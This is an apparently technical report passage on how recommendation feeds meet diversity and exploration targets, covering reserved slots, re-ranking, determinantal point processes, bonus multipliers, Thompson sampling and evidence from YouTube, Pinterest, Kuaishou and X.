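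Reviewers should check the software's labels by hand because some will be wrong. Suppose the software labels 10% of the posts Martin receives as astronomy, and reviewers check a sample of 200 of these and find that only 120 are about astronomy. The real share is then about 6%, plus any astronomy posts the software missed, which reviewers can estimate from a second sample of the rest of the feed. Both samples should come from posts the feed served, because mistakes will be more common there than in the platform's stock as a whole. A football clip mislabelled as astronomy will probably have a higher predicted score for Martin than a real astronomy post, so the system will choose it first to fill the quota.

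A platform can also place the unfamiliar posts further down than most users scroll. Comparing their share of the slate with their share of the posts that appeared on users' screens would reveal this. The RADio experiments were an extreme case, because the recommenders only reordered a fixed set of articles. When Vrijenhoek and colleagues counted the whole list without position weights, three of the five metrics showed no divergence between the recommended and available articles, because they were the same articles. Testing the measure on a random or deliberately bad ranking would show whether it can give a failing result.

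Measuring the mix across all users can also hide failures in individual feeds. If Martin sees only football and his neighbour only politics, their combined feeds are balanced. Kruse and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. Their method brought the pooled recommendations close to the editors' target mix, but the average KL divergence of individual users' lists fell only from 3.80 to 3.42. An older method that adjusts each list separately reached 0.50. A newspaper that cares about its overall output may accept a close match in the pooled mix, but a rule meant to protect individual readers needs to measure the percentage of users whose own feed misses the target.

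Finally, a feed may meet its target without changing in any other respect. The lists that Li and colleagues built matched their targets for sentiment and party mentions. News categories, for which they had set no target, remained about as unequal as in the ordinary recommenders they tested. An audit should therefore also check a few attributes that have no target.

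## Assembling a feed that meets the target

Engineers have several ways to choose which posts to drop from a feed to meet a written target. We can compare them with a small example. Suppose the ranking model has scored the candidates for Martin's next ten posts. His ten best familiar posts score 0.30, 0.29 and so on down to 0.21, a total of 2.55. The retrieval systems found only three posts on subjects new to him, scoring 0.18, 0.15 and 0.12. Sorting by score would fill all ten places with familiar posts, but the target requires two unfamiliar ones.

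### Reserved slots

The simplest method is to set places aside. If sorting alone would give fewer than k unfamiliar posts in a slate of n, the system uses

slate = the (n − k) best familiar posts + the k best unfamiliar posts

Reserving two places for unfamiliar posts replaces the familiar posts at 0.22 and 0.21 with unfamiliar ones at 0.18 and 0.15. The total falls 3.9%, from 2.55 to 2.45.

| Unfamiliar posts required | Post added | Post removed | Extra cost | Total score |
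|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | 2.55 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 2.52 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 2.45 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 2.34 |

Each extra place given to unfamiliar posts lowers predicted engagement by more than the one before, because the familiar post it removes scores higher and the unfamiliar post it adds scores lower. The shadow price of a goal is the predicted engagement lost by tightening it by one more unit. If the requirement is one unfamiliar post, the shadow price of raising it to two is 0.07. If the scores are click probabilities, that is a predicted loss of seven clicks per hundred slates. Someone choosing a target can judge that figure more easily than an overall percentage, though it is only as reliable as the model's predictions.

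The designer still has to decide where to put the reserved places. With the logarithmic discount, two posts in positions 3 and 7 get 18% of the position-weighted exposure, compared with 13% in positions 9 and 10.

Reserved slots are the best choice when every slate must meet a single minimum. They also suit content with unreliable scores, since the unfamiliar posts compete only with one another. But the system will fill a reserved slot with a terrible post if it has nothing better, so a sensible version sets a score threshold and opens the slot to other posts when no unfamiliar post reaches it.

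### Greedy re-ranking

Reserved slots require a label for every post. Greedy re-ranking requires only a measure of how alike two posts are, usually a number from 0 to 1. The algorithm fills the slate from the top, and for each place it picks the post with the highest value of

(1 − λ) × score − λ × similarity to the most similar post already chosen

Maximal marginal relevance builds a feed one item at a time, weighing each candidate's relevance score against a second term that rewards difference from the items already chosen. The weight on the second term is λ. When λ is 0, the algorithm sorts by score, and when λ is 1, it ignores the scores. Kaya and Bridge, in *A Comparison of Calibrated and Intent-Aware Recommendations*, trace this kind of re-ranking to work by Carbonell and Goldstein in 1998. The same procedure can also be used for calibration by changing the second term.

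Suppose all Martin's familiar posts are about football. Two posts on the same subject have a similarity of 0.9, two on different subjects have a similarity of 0.1, and λ is 0.2. The football post that scores 0.30 takes first place. For second place, the next football post, which scores 0.29, has an adjusted score of 0.8 × 0.29 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.052. An astronomy post that scores 0.18 has an adjusted score of 0.8 × 0.18 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.124, so it takes second place. If λ were below about 0.12, the football post would take second place instead.

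If the other two unfamiliar posts are also about astronomy, the algorithm treats them as repeats and fills the remaining places with football, but if they are about chemistry and sailing, both get in. So the same setting can produce one unfamiliar post or three, when the target was two. The algorithm would also have counted a recipe as adding variety, even though Martin already reads recipes. Greedy re-ranking therefore works well for reducing repetition when nobody has set a number, but it is a poor way to guarantee a set share.

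The results also depend on how the designer defines an interest. Using film and music data, Kaya and Bridge compared interests based on labels such as genre with interests based on groups of similar items in each user's history. The groups gave the most accurate recommendations, and one method that used them lost the least relevance as diversity increased. Because the tests used recorded data, they can't establish what users would have noticed.

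### Determinantal point processes

Maximal marginal relevance compares a candidate only with the most similar post already chosen. A determinantal point process (DPP) is a probability model that evaluates a whole set of posts together. It starts from a table, L, with a row and a column for every candidate. In a common version, the entry for posts i and j is

L(i, j) = score of i × score of j × similarity of i and j

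where each post has a similarity of 1 to itself. The probability of a set is proportional to the determinant of the part of the table that covers it. The determinant is a single number calculated from a square table, and for two posts it equals

(first score)² × (second score)² × (1 − similarity²)

Martin's two best football posts get 0.0014. The best football post paired with the astronomy post gets 0.0029, about twice as much, even though the astronomy post has a lower score than the second football post. Two identical posts get zero. For larger sets, each post is like an arrow whose length is its score and whose direction is its content. The determinant is the square of the volume the arrows span, so it is small when several point in similar directions.

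Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large set of candidates. Systems usually build the set greedily, at each step adding the post that increases the determinant most. A fast version takes time proportional to the number of candidates times the square of the slate's length. Another version requires variety only among posts near one another, which suits a long feed.

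A DPP is worth using when posts overlap in several ways at once and the platform has enough data to learn which overlaps bother people. It is harder to explain than a reserved slot and doesn't guarantee a share of any kind of content. Platforms still use the method. *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues, 2025) studies it at pass Culture, a French public programme meant to broaden its users' cultural habits.

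### YouTube's home-page experiment

The best-known test of a DPP took place on YouTube, and Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes*. Many recommenders return large numbers of very similar items. Engineers usually dealt with this through hand-written rules, which Wilhelm and colleagues considered a poor model of how much variety users want. They instead trained a DPP on examples of users' preferences, used an approximate algorithm to make it fast enough for live use, and applied it to the home page in a re-ranking step.

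Wilhelm and colleagues found that engagement rose on live traffic in both the short and the long term. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a review of what 15 online platforms have learned from experiments, reports that YouTube ran the experiment for more than four months. The number of users who watched at least one video a day increased, and the effect became "even more pronounced over time".

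Sigerson and colleagues cite this as an example of a wider pattern of effects on whether people come back that keep changing after a typical test ends. Participants in their workshop said that on social media, a change in ranking takes about a month to reach half its long-run effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a two-week test would measure about 28% of it and a four-month test about 94%.

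The YouTube result is good evidence that a slate with a lower total score can bring more people back. But it comes from one video service in 2018, and the model reduced similarity without setting a quota for unfamiliar subjects or opposing views.

Later work at YouTube tried to diversify by what the user might want from a visit. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024) describes a system that starts with a probability for each possible intent and fills the page from the top. After placing each video, it assumes the user didn't want it and updates the probabilities. Suppose there is a 70% chance that Martin wants football highlights and a 30% chance that he wants a recipe. The system first places a highlights video that has a 60% chance of satisfying him if he wants highlights. It then assumes the video didn't satisfy him, which lowers the chance that he wants highlights to 0.28 ÷ 0.58 = 48%,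 so a recipe may well come next.

### Constrained optimisation and the size of the bonus

Constrained optimisation starts from the target itself. Let s be a post's score, let u be 1 if the post is unfamiliar and 0 if not, and let x be 1 if the post is in the slate and 0 if not. The task is to

maximise Σ s·x, subject to Σ x = 10 and Σ u·x ≥ 2

A standard technique replaces the second requirement with a multiplier, μ, which acts as a bonus for each unfamiliar post:

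maximise Σ (s + μ·u)·x, subject to Σ x = 10

The system adds μ to the score of every unfamiliar post and then sorts as usual. To find the right value, it raises μ when the slate has too few unfamiliar posts and lowers μ when it has too many.

For Martin, a bonus of just over 0.07 is enough. It lifts the unfamiliar post at 0.15 to just over 0.22, ahead of the familiar post at 0.22, and lifts the one at 0.18 to just over 0.25. The slate then contains the same ten posts as with two reserved slots. Any bonus between 0.07 and 0.11 gives this result, because an unfamiliar post replaces a familiar one whenever the gap between their original scores is smaller than the bonus. The order can still differ. Sorting by the increased scores puts the two unfamiliar posts sixth and tenth, while sorting the same ten posts by their original scores puts them ninth and tenth.

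An engineer could set the bonus at 0.08 for everyone. The following example shows how that would affect Martin and two other invented users, one who clicks often and one who rarely does.

| User | Familiar posts | Unfamiliar posts | Unfamiliar posts in the ten with a bonus of 0.08 | Bonus needed for exactly two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin | 0.30 to 0.21 | 0.18, 0.15, 0.12 | 2 | just over 0.07 |
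| Heavy clicker | 0.60 to 0.51 | 0.40, 0.38, 0.36 | 0 | just over 0.14 |
| Rare clicker | 0.100 to 0.055 | 0.050, 0.045, 0.040, 0.035, 0.030 | 5 | just over 0.015 |

Adding a fixed bonus to the scores of target items limits how much predicted score the feed gives up to include each one. The share of these items still varies from person to person, because the difference in score between them and the items they would replace depends on how often each person clicks and how well the model predicts their behavior. A quota fixes the share, but the predicted score given up to meet it varies from person to person.

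A uniform bonus makes sense if the target applies to all users together. Suppose the three slates must contain six unfamiliar posts between them. Giving each user two would lower the total score by 0.37. A bonus of 0.05 for every user also produces six, but lowers the total by only 0.155, because it puts unfamiliar posts where they reduce the score least. However, the rare clicker gets five of them, Martin gets one and the heavy clicker gets none, so the uniform bonus fails if the aim is to widen each person's feed.

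When a single slate has only one minimum to meet, reserving slots gives the same result without the search for μ. Multipliers are more useful when there are several goals, since each goal can have its own multiplier, or when a target covers many slates.

### A controller that corrects the share over time

The right bonus changes as the news, the supply of posts and the user's habits change. A controller measures the share after each slate, or each day, and adjusts the bonus:

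new bonus = old bonus + gain × (target share − actual share)

The gain determines how strongly the controller reacts. Suppose Martin's bonus is 0.05, which gets him one unfamiliar post in ten, and the target is 20%. With a gain of 0.3, the bonus rises by 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03, to 0.08. His next slate has two unfamiliar posts, so the bonus stays at 0.08. Then the World Cup begins, and the scores of his familiar posts all rise by 0.06. The next slate has no unfamiliar posts, so the controller raises the bonus to 0.14. The slate after that has two again.

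With a gain of 1, the bonus would jump from 0.05 to 0.15 and bring in all three unfamiliar posts. The controller would then cut the bonus back to 0.05, which brings in only one, and keep alternating between the two values. Martin's average share of unfamiliar posts would be exactly 20%, although none of his slates would contain two of them. A lower gain avoids this but makes the controller respond more slowly.

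If the retrieval systems find no unfamiliar posts for ten slates in a row, the controller raises the bonus for such posts from 0.08 to 0.68, even though there are none to apply it to. The first slate with a good supply of unfamiliar posts would then contain only those posts. An upper limit on the bonus prevents this.

A controller is the natural choice for a target measured over a day or a week, when an occasional miss is acceptable. If every slate has to comply, the system also needs reserved slots in case the controller misses the target.

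### The rules in X's published code

X combines several of these methods. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that the platform's August 2026 code gives exact settings for its adjustments to repeated authors and unfollowed accounts.

For repeated posts by one author, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of that code, gives the series: the first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%. Each step halves the remaining distance to a floor of 25%, so

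multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^(number of earlier posts by the same author)

If Martin's three best posts all came from one football club, the second would fall from 0.29 to 0.18 and the third from 0.28 to 0.12, both below the 0.21 cutoff for his current list. But the count restarts with each ranking slate, according to *X published the real rules of reach* (2026). An account that spaces out its posts can appear with no reduction in score every time Martin opens the app, so the rule doesn't cap its share of what he sees in a day.

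The out-of-network factor still multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, so such a post needs a score a third higher to match an original post from a followed account. According to the walk-through, the same factor applies to replies and reposts from followed accounts. *X published the real rules of reach* also lists a stricter factor of 0.5, labelled "topic out-of-network".

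Like a fixed bonus, these multipliers don't set a share of the feed. Four people who counted the posts in their own X feeds in 2026 found that between 5% and 27% came from accounts they followed. The sample is tiny, but strangers' posts filled most of those feeds, and their share varied considerably between users.

X can also run a DPP on roughly the top 150 posts, set to 0.65 on a scale from 0 (prioritise variety) to 1 (prioritise the scores). Antipov writes that this step rearranges posts so that neighbours are less alike, but according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the system then sorts the chosen posts by their original scores. If so, the DPP changes which posts are included, but similar posts can still appear next to each other.

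The latest release, from early December 2026, brought new weights and labels, but Mick reports no change to the author or out-of-network multipliers. He lists two further rules that X has built but left switched off. The first would show only the highest-scoring copy when several accounts post the same image. The second would cut the scores of strangers' posts by 70% if they had unusually many reposts for their number of likes, or far more link clicks than usual. Mick also found that one switch for the new labels is missing from the public code, so outsiders can't always tell which rules are live.

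### When the feed still misses the target

A log of the final feed can show a shortfall but not its cause. To find the cause, the platform has to count the eligible posts after every stage. The invented logs below are for three requests that should each have produced two unfamiliar posts.

| Unfamiliar posts | Too few candidates | Removed later | Conflicting goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 1 | 40 | 40 |
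| Left after ranking | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Chosen for the slate | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Shown to the user | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If too few candidates count toward the target, assembly cannot meet it. Raising the bonus makes no difference, and a controller will raise it to its limit and keep it there. The shortage can also arise between stages. If 400 of Kuaishou's 8,000 candidates were unfamiliar but none of the last 10 were, retrieval would have worked well, but the ranking stages, which can suppress novel topics, would have removed the unfamiliar items. The remedy is to reserve places for such items at each cut as well as in the final slate. Refreshing the feed may not add unfamiliar posts either. For three minutes after a request, X can reuse the candidates it has already scored.

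If a later stage changes the mix, the slate logged at assembly can meet the target while the one the user sees misses it. This could happen at several points in X's system. It selects 50 posts but shows only 35, because visibility checks after ranking remove some. It also applies 26 checks only to posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Suppose a slate is 20% unfamiliar at assembly, and the checks then remove 40% of the unfamiliar posts but only 10% of the familiar ones. The unfamiliar share falls to about 14%.

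Reordering posts can also make a feed miss its target. If a designer added five unfamiliar posts to a list of 50 and then sorted it by score, all five might end up in the last 15 places and never appear. X rearranges ordinary posts after ranking to place advertisements next to suitable content, which can change position-weighted exposure even if no post is removed. The platform should log a reason for each removal and move, check the target again after the last stage, and keep a few spare unfamiliar posts to add if the feed falls short.

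When goals conflict, plenty of eligible posts reach the assembly stage, but the system doesn't choose them. Suppose Martin's ten places must include three unfamiliar posts, four from accounts he follows and four on politics. That adds up to eleven, so at least one post must count towards two goals. If he follows a few politicians, their posts count as both politics and followed accounts, and everything fits. If he follows only football clubs, there may be no slate that satisfies all three goals, even though the same rules work for another user.

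When a feed cannot meet all its goals at once, the logs show this differently depending on the method. An exact solver reports that no solution exists. With multipliers, the bonuses for the competing goals rise together while at least one share stays below its target. With reserved slots, the code may apply the rules one after another and let the last one overwrite the others. The last rule then in effect takes priority, and the log shows its goal always met and another often missed.

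A designer can make that decision openly by giving each goal a penalty for falling short:

maximise total score − Σ (penalty for each goal × number of posts missing from it)

The system then gives up the goals with the lowest penalties first. But a low penalty can also weaken a goal that the system could have met. If the penalty for a missing unfamiliar post is 0.05, Martin gets only one, because adding a second would lower the feed's score by 0.07. The log should record the shortfall on each goal and how much the score would drop if the system eliminated it, so that reviewers can tell whether the target was impossible to meet or the penalty was too low.

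## Reserving slots for new and little-seen items

A football podcast with thirty listeners may be excellent, but a recommender has almost no evidence of that. Ranking models rely heavily on each item's past clicks and likes, and a new item has none. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that ranking models at the image-sharing site Pinterest tend to underestimate engagement with new posts and overestimate it with old ones. One of Pinterest's retrieval systems makes this worse because it finds posts through the boards where users have saved them, and a new post is on few boards or none. A low prediction keeps an item out of feeds, so the item can't collect the engagement that would correct the prediction. Item exploration breaks this feedback loop by showing the item to some users before there is evidence to justify it.

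### How a reserved slot works

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Fresh Content Needs More Attention*, describe a policy that reserves one slot in each feed on a Google platform with billions of users. The main recommender fills all the other places. For the reserved slot, the system goes through five steps:

1. It limits the candidates to items that are only a few days old or have had few positive interactions.
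2. A retrieval model nominates the 50 that best match the user's history.
3. A filter removes any item that users have already watched a set number of times.
4. A fast scoring step keeps the 10 with the most promising early feedback, which here means clicks followed by at least ten seconds of viewing.
5. The main ranking model picks one of the 10.

The eligibility rule determines who benefits from reserved slots. A rule based only on age admits the latest video from a star with millions of followers, while one based only on interactions keeps admitting old videos that failed to attract viewers. Kuaishou uses both criteria, counting a video as new if it is at most 24 hours old and has fewer than 50,000 views, according to *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Cold-start Recommendation* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

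The retrieval model in step 2 has to select items without relying on past engagement with them. Wang and colleagues removed each item's identity and popularity from the model's inputs, leaving features such as topic and language. The number of items that reached 1,000 impressions in a day rose by 3.3%, and users spent 2.6% more time on new content. But since the model still matches items to the user's history, Martin will mostly see new football videos in his reserved slot.

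The limit in step 3 is a graduation threshold, the point after which an item has to compete unaided. Pinterest sets its threshold where the uncertainty about an item's engagement rate drops sharply. If a podcast's true click rate is 6%, the standard error of the measured rate is 2.4 percentage points after 100 impressions and 0.75 after 1,000. With a threshold of 100 impressions, many items would graduate or fail by luck. A much higher threshold would use up impressions that other new items need.

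In a one-month test of the single slot, 7.2% more items received over 1,000 impressions a day. Time spent on the platform fell by 0.12%, while time spent on content from small creators rose by 5.5%.

### Splitting the catalogue as well as the users

An ordinary A/B test compares users randomly assigned to the old system with users randomly assigned to the new one. This works badly for item exploration because both groups draw on the same catalogue. If users in the test group discover and like the football podcast, their responses lead the main recommender to show it to the control group too. Trying out weak items therefore worsens results only in the test group, while finding good ones improves results in both.

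Su and colleagues therefore split the items as well. In their design, 5% of users might see only one random 5% of the catalogue, while another 5% of users see only a different 5%. All the items from one creator go to the same group. The share of items has to match the share of users, because if 5% of users explored the whole catalogue, each item would get too little extra exposure to make a difference.

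An experiment on a short-video platform used this design to compare a system without explicit exploration with one that reserved slots for new and little-seen videos. Only the positive interactions that a video received after graduating counted, so the reserved slots could not directly inflate the results.

| Positive interactions after graduation | Period | Increase in the number of videos reaching this level |
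|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | 119.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | 58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | 48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | 51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | 53.8% |

The gains stayed near 50% up to 10 million interactions, which is strong evidence that the old system had been missing future hits. If the slots had only briefly boosted mediocre videos, the gains would have shrunk towards zero at the higher levels.

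Part of the increase, though, came from creators in the exploration group making more videos that succeeded, which kept widening the gap between the groups. The figures therefore combine better discovery with a change in what people uploaded. They also measure how many videos succeeded, not how satisfied viewers were. Users have limited time, so some of the new hits presumably replaced other videos they would have enjoyed. A platform that already explores should expect a smaller gain.

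Gudmundsson and colleagues considered the same design for Pinterest but rejected it because splitting every collection of images, videos and products across search and two kinds of feed would have cost too much. Users who can see only a small part of the catalogue also have a worse experience, which distorts engagement measurements and limits how many tests can run at once. Pinterest runs ordinary A/B tests instead and counts positive engagement with items that have neither graduated nor proved unpopular. The control group still receives some of the benefit, so the tests probably understate the gain, but Gudmundsson and colleagues found this leakage to be minimal.

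### From a larger catalogue to satisfied users

In another experiment, Su and colleagues shrank the catalogue to test whether users benefit from a larger number of successful items. For four weeks, they hid a random share of videos from each user in the test group. The hidden videos stayed the same for each user but varied between users, so no video disappeared from the platform. The retrieval systems fetched extra candidates to replace the hidden ones, so the ranking model had as many to choose from as before.

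The outcome was the daily number of people who had a satisfying interaction on the platform, as predicted by a model of survey answers. This number fell, and the loss grew over the four weeks and was roughly proportional to the reduction in discoverable videos.

Su and colleagues conclude that exploration improves long-term satisfaction, because it enlarges the discoverable catalogue and a smaller catalogue makes users less satisfied. Neither experiment tested both steps together. Hiding random videos removes some that a user would have loved, including established favourites, while exploration adds videos that may closely resemble what is already there. Adding videos could therefore affect satisfaction much less than removing them. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the linear relationship may hold only within a certain range and that the benefit could level off as the catalogue grows.

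Pinterest has more direct evidence from an experiment in which one group of users sees only content created before the experiment began. Another group also gets new content, but Pinterest randomly removes an equal amount of content from that group's catalogue to keep the two catalogues the same size. In 2025, the group with new content had 18.5% more shopping sessions, and the gain in other sessions was several times smaller. This shows that new content is valuable to users, especially for shopping. The experiment doesn't isolate the value of exploration, because a system that gave new items no special treatment would still show some of them.

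Exploration can also improve the data used to train ranking models. In a three-month test, Su and colleagues trained one copy of a ranking model on logs from users who received exploration and another on logs from users who did not. They used both copies to serve users with exploration turned off. Users were more satisfied with the model trained on the exploration logs, and its advantage grew over time.

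### Thompson sampling as an alternative to fixed slots

A system can also explore without reserving slots, by taking the uncertainty of each prediction into account. Bandit algorithms do this. They are named after a gambler choosing between a slot machine that has paid well and others he has hardly tried. In Thompson sampling, the system draws a random score for each item from its range of plausible scores, then ranks the items by those scores. An item with a long record gets nearly the same score every time, but a new item's scores vary widely, so it occasionally ranks first.

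Su and colleagues used a version called a neural linear bandit. The last layer of their ranking network describes each pairing of a user and a video with a list of 128 numbers, φ. The system draws the score from a normal distribution with

mean = φᵀβ

variance = σ² φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ

Σ = εI + the sum of φφᵀ over all past examples

Here β is the set of weights that turns φ into a prediction, σ² controls the amount of exploration, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable. The matrix Σ records which kinds of pairing the training data contain. The more past examples a pairing resembles, the smaller its variance.

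Suppose φ has only two numbers, (1, 0) for a football clip and (0, 1) for an astronomy video, and σ is 1. If the data contain 400 examples like the clip and 4 like the astronomy video, the standard deviations are 1/√400 = 0.05 for the clip and 1/√4 = 0.5 for the video. The model predicts a 6% chance that Martin will click the clip and a 4% chance that he will click the astronomy video. Sampling takes place on the log-odds scale, where these are −2.75 and −3.18. On one request, the draws might be −2.72 and −2.50, which convert back to 6.2% and 7.6%, so the astronomy video ranks higher.

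This would happen on about 20% of requests, whereas ordinary sorting would never put the astronomy video first. After 40 examples with the same average result, its standard deviation would be 0.16 and it would rank first only about 0.5% of the time. Exploration therefore decreases as examples accumulate, without anyone setting a threshold for when a video stops being treated as new.

In a six-week test of the bandit, positive interactions with new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age. The number of satisfied daily users also rose, and people responded positively to 1.25% more topics. In a separate test that split the catalogue, 5.3% more videos reached 100 positive interactions within a week of exploration, and 5.7% more reached 1,000. These gains are far below the 119.4% and 58.5% from reserved slots, though the tests did not compare equal amounts of exploration. The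 bandit's benefit to users, however, was measured directly.

The bandit doesn't guarantee new items any share of the feed. Its uncertainty about a video correlated only moderately with the video's age (−0.35) and popularity (−0.26). A new football clip that resembles thousands of old ones would get little extra exposure, because the bandit's uncertainty about it would be low. A platform that promises creators exposure therefore needs reserved slots, and a bandit can then choose which items fill them. Wang and colleagues filled their single reserved slot this way, using Thompson sampling in the fast scoring step.

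Pinterest's later results suggest that the choice of bandit matters less than how the rest of the system treats new items. On its page of related posts, a separate retrieval pool for promising new items raised engagement with under-explored content by 16.9%, and better inputs to the ranking model raised it by 18.5%. A simple bonus that shrinks as an item gains impressions added 3.1%, and replacing that bonus with a neural linear bandit added another 5.3%. Gudmundsson and colleagues argue that correcting the models' bias against new content reduces the need for explicit exploration and the short-term loss of engagement it causes. In 2025, 41% more items graduated within 28 days than in 2024, though other changes at Pinterest may have contributed.

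### Slots filled with poor items

Many new items are bad, so giving every item the same exposure allowance is wasteful. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, point out that some items would succeed without help, others will fail however often the system shows them, and a few would succeed with slightly more exposure than the allowance permits. Their system at Google predicts how much exposure each item needs. It gives likely successes just enough, borderline items the maximum, and unlikely successes an amount that depends on early feedback, in case the prediction is wrong. Google has deployed the system, but the paper gives no figures for its effect on users.

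*Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (2025), by the same team, takes a different approach, using a filter that withholds a new video from users who are unlikely to enjoy it. If 40% of viewers so far were satisfied, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the filter hides the video from anyone whose predicted chance of satisfaction is below 30%. In a live test, the platform used 20% fewer exploration impressions, yet the number of videos that its main system could recommend grew by 10%. Users were also more satisfied with the new videos they saw. These results qualify the earlier ones by showing that a platform can sometimes discover more items with less exploration traffic.

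A badly chosen starting assumption can also put too many weak items in a feed. Thompson sampling often starts each new item with a uniform distribution, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The new item would then win 94% of the draws against an established item with a known rate of 6%. The system corrects this as feedback arrives, but on the gaming platform Roblox that takes three to seven hours.

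*Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces a uniform prior with one that gives a new game thumbnail a chosen chance of beating the current best. In a 20-day test with this chance set at 10%, the share of impressions that went to thumbnails that eventually lost fell from 64.1% to 50.6%. The rate at which people went on to play a game for a minimum time rose by about 0.2%. The old system also discarded all its data on existing thumbnails whenever a new one arrived, and this difference probably explains some of the improvement.

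Early feedback can also mislead. Chen and colleagues found that new videos on Kuaishou were over-represented among videos with high clickbait scores, and appeared more often in the last three positions of a session than in the first three. A bad video can get enough clicks to graduate because its title is misleading, while a good video may fail because users never scrolled down to it. Counting only clicks followed by real viewing reduces the clickbait problem, and the position-weighted exposure described earlier could help with the position problem.

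### Effects on creators

Guaranteed exposure gives creators a reason to keep posting. In the one-month test of a single slot, creators whose items were in the exploration group uploaded more, and the difference was still growing when the test ended. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect on Kwai, Kuaishou's short-video app. For each new video, the system looks for 200 users who are likely to respond to it, and it reserves 2% of all exposures for these matches. After 21 days, the number of creators posting per day was 2.9% higher than under the old system, which already favoured new items. Measures of user activity did not fall.

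Nguyen (2025), in *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic*, uses a mathematical model to determine when guaranteed exposure encourages quality. Creators in the model decide how much effort to put in before they publish. They then receive a fixed number of trial impressions, and those who pass a publicly stated threshold get much more exposure. Creators have the strongest incentive to put in effort when it makes a large difference to their chance of passing.

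For example, suppose a creator can raise a video's click rate from 5% to 6%, and the trial lasts 100 impressions.

| Clicks needed to graduate | Chance of passing at 5% | Chance of passing at 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 38% | 56% |
| 12 | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The extra work is worthwhile only with the middle threshold. Nguyen also finds that the platform should give the guaranteed impressions as early as possible, and that a small payment for graduating can strengthen the incentive. The model assumes that creators know the rule and can't fake engagement, so it is more useful for setting thresholds than for predicting how creators will behave.

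Creators also judge the policy by what they can see. Roblox identified winning thumbnails as often when it gave new ones a 3% chance of being shown as when it gave them a 10% chance. But developers could barely see the 3% on their traffic charts and took it for neglect, so Roblox launched the 10% version.

### Flooding the quota

If every upload gets 200 trial views, a creator who posts the same video ten times gets 2,000. Shin, Lee and Ok (2021), in *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication*, proved that under a standard bandit algorithm, creators always gain by submitting more copies. Their algorithm first chooses a creator, based on the results of all that creator's items, and then chooses one of the items. Copies therefore bring no extra trial views, and they make it harder for the system to identify the creator's best work. The method depends on knowing who owns each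 item, so someone with ten accounts could still get round it.

People can use generative AI to flood a quota with items that are not copies. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the music service was receiving 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new uploads at the peak in June 2026. Deezer detects these tracks and excludes them from its algorithmic recommendations. An eligibility rule like this protects the quota but also excludes any AI-generated track that listeners would have liked.

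Without such a rule, each trial becomes less informative as uploads increase. Suppose a platform has a million exploration impressions a day. With 10,000 uploads, each gets 100 impressions, and an item with a 6% click rate would get six clicks on average. With 100,000 uploads, each gets 10 impressions, and 54% of items with that click rate would get no clicks.

In *After One-Click Video*, Zou and Xu (2026) argue that a surge of mass-produced videos also makes passing a trial a weaker sign of quality. Suppose, for illustration, that a trial passes 90% of good videos and 10% of mediocre ones. If 5% of uploads are good, about 32% of the videos that pass are good. If only 0.05% of uploads are good, less than 0.5% of the videos that pass are. Zou and Xu report the surge from their own observation as video producers, since platforms have published no figures for it, but the same effect would occur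 in any trial that passes some mediocre videos. Pinterest reduces the problem by predicting engagement from an item's content and its provider's record, and giving trials only to the most promising items.

### Spreading the cost among users

A system that matches each untested item with its best audience can choose the same users repeatedly. Chen and colleagues found that, without a limit, their system on Kwai matched some users with more than 10,000 new videos and many others with none. They set a maximum of ten per user. They also restricted the matches to users predicted by a model to open the app the next day, which raised the share of matched users who did from 49% to 82%.

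With a limit like this, a designer can also calculate how much exploration a platform has room for. Kwai receives about 4 million videos a day, so showing each one to 200 viewers would take 800 million places. If the app has 100 million users and 30% of them visit daily, reserving ten places per visitor provides only 300 million. Kwai has more users than this example assumes, but a designer should do the calculation before promising every creator an audience.

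Showing everyone the same number of trial items can affect some users more than others. In the test of a single reserved slot, Wang and colleagues compared two retrieval models, one for items with almost no feedback and one that learned from the first few reactions. Occasional visitors clicked on suggestions from both at similar rates, but regular users clicked much less on those from the first model. Using the second model for 40% of regular users and no occasional visitors raised the rate of clicks followed by real viewing by 4.5%, with no measurable loss in the number of new items that got exposure.

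## Introducing people to interests they have not shown

Martin's feed stays mostly about football even when some slots are reserved for new items. User exploration instead shows him subjects missing from his record, such as astronomy or sailing. He may already like some of them. For example, he could own a telescope and read about astronomy on other sites.

### What counts as unfamiliar

A simple rule is that a subject is unfamiliar to Martin if he has not interacted with anything on it for a certain period. The choice of period matters a lot. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, divided the items on a Google platform into 10,000 topics. When they looked back one day, 36% of the examples in their data counted as unfamiliar and enjoyable. The share fell to 19% for one week and 12% for one year. So more than a third of the examples that counted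 under the one-week rule were on topics the user had watched within the past year.

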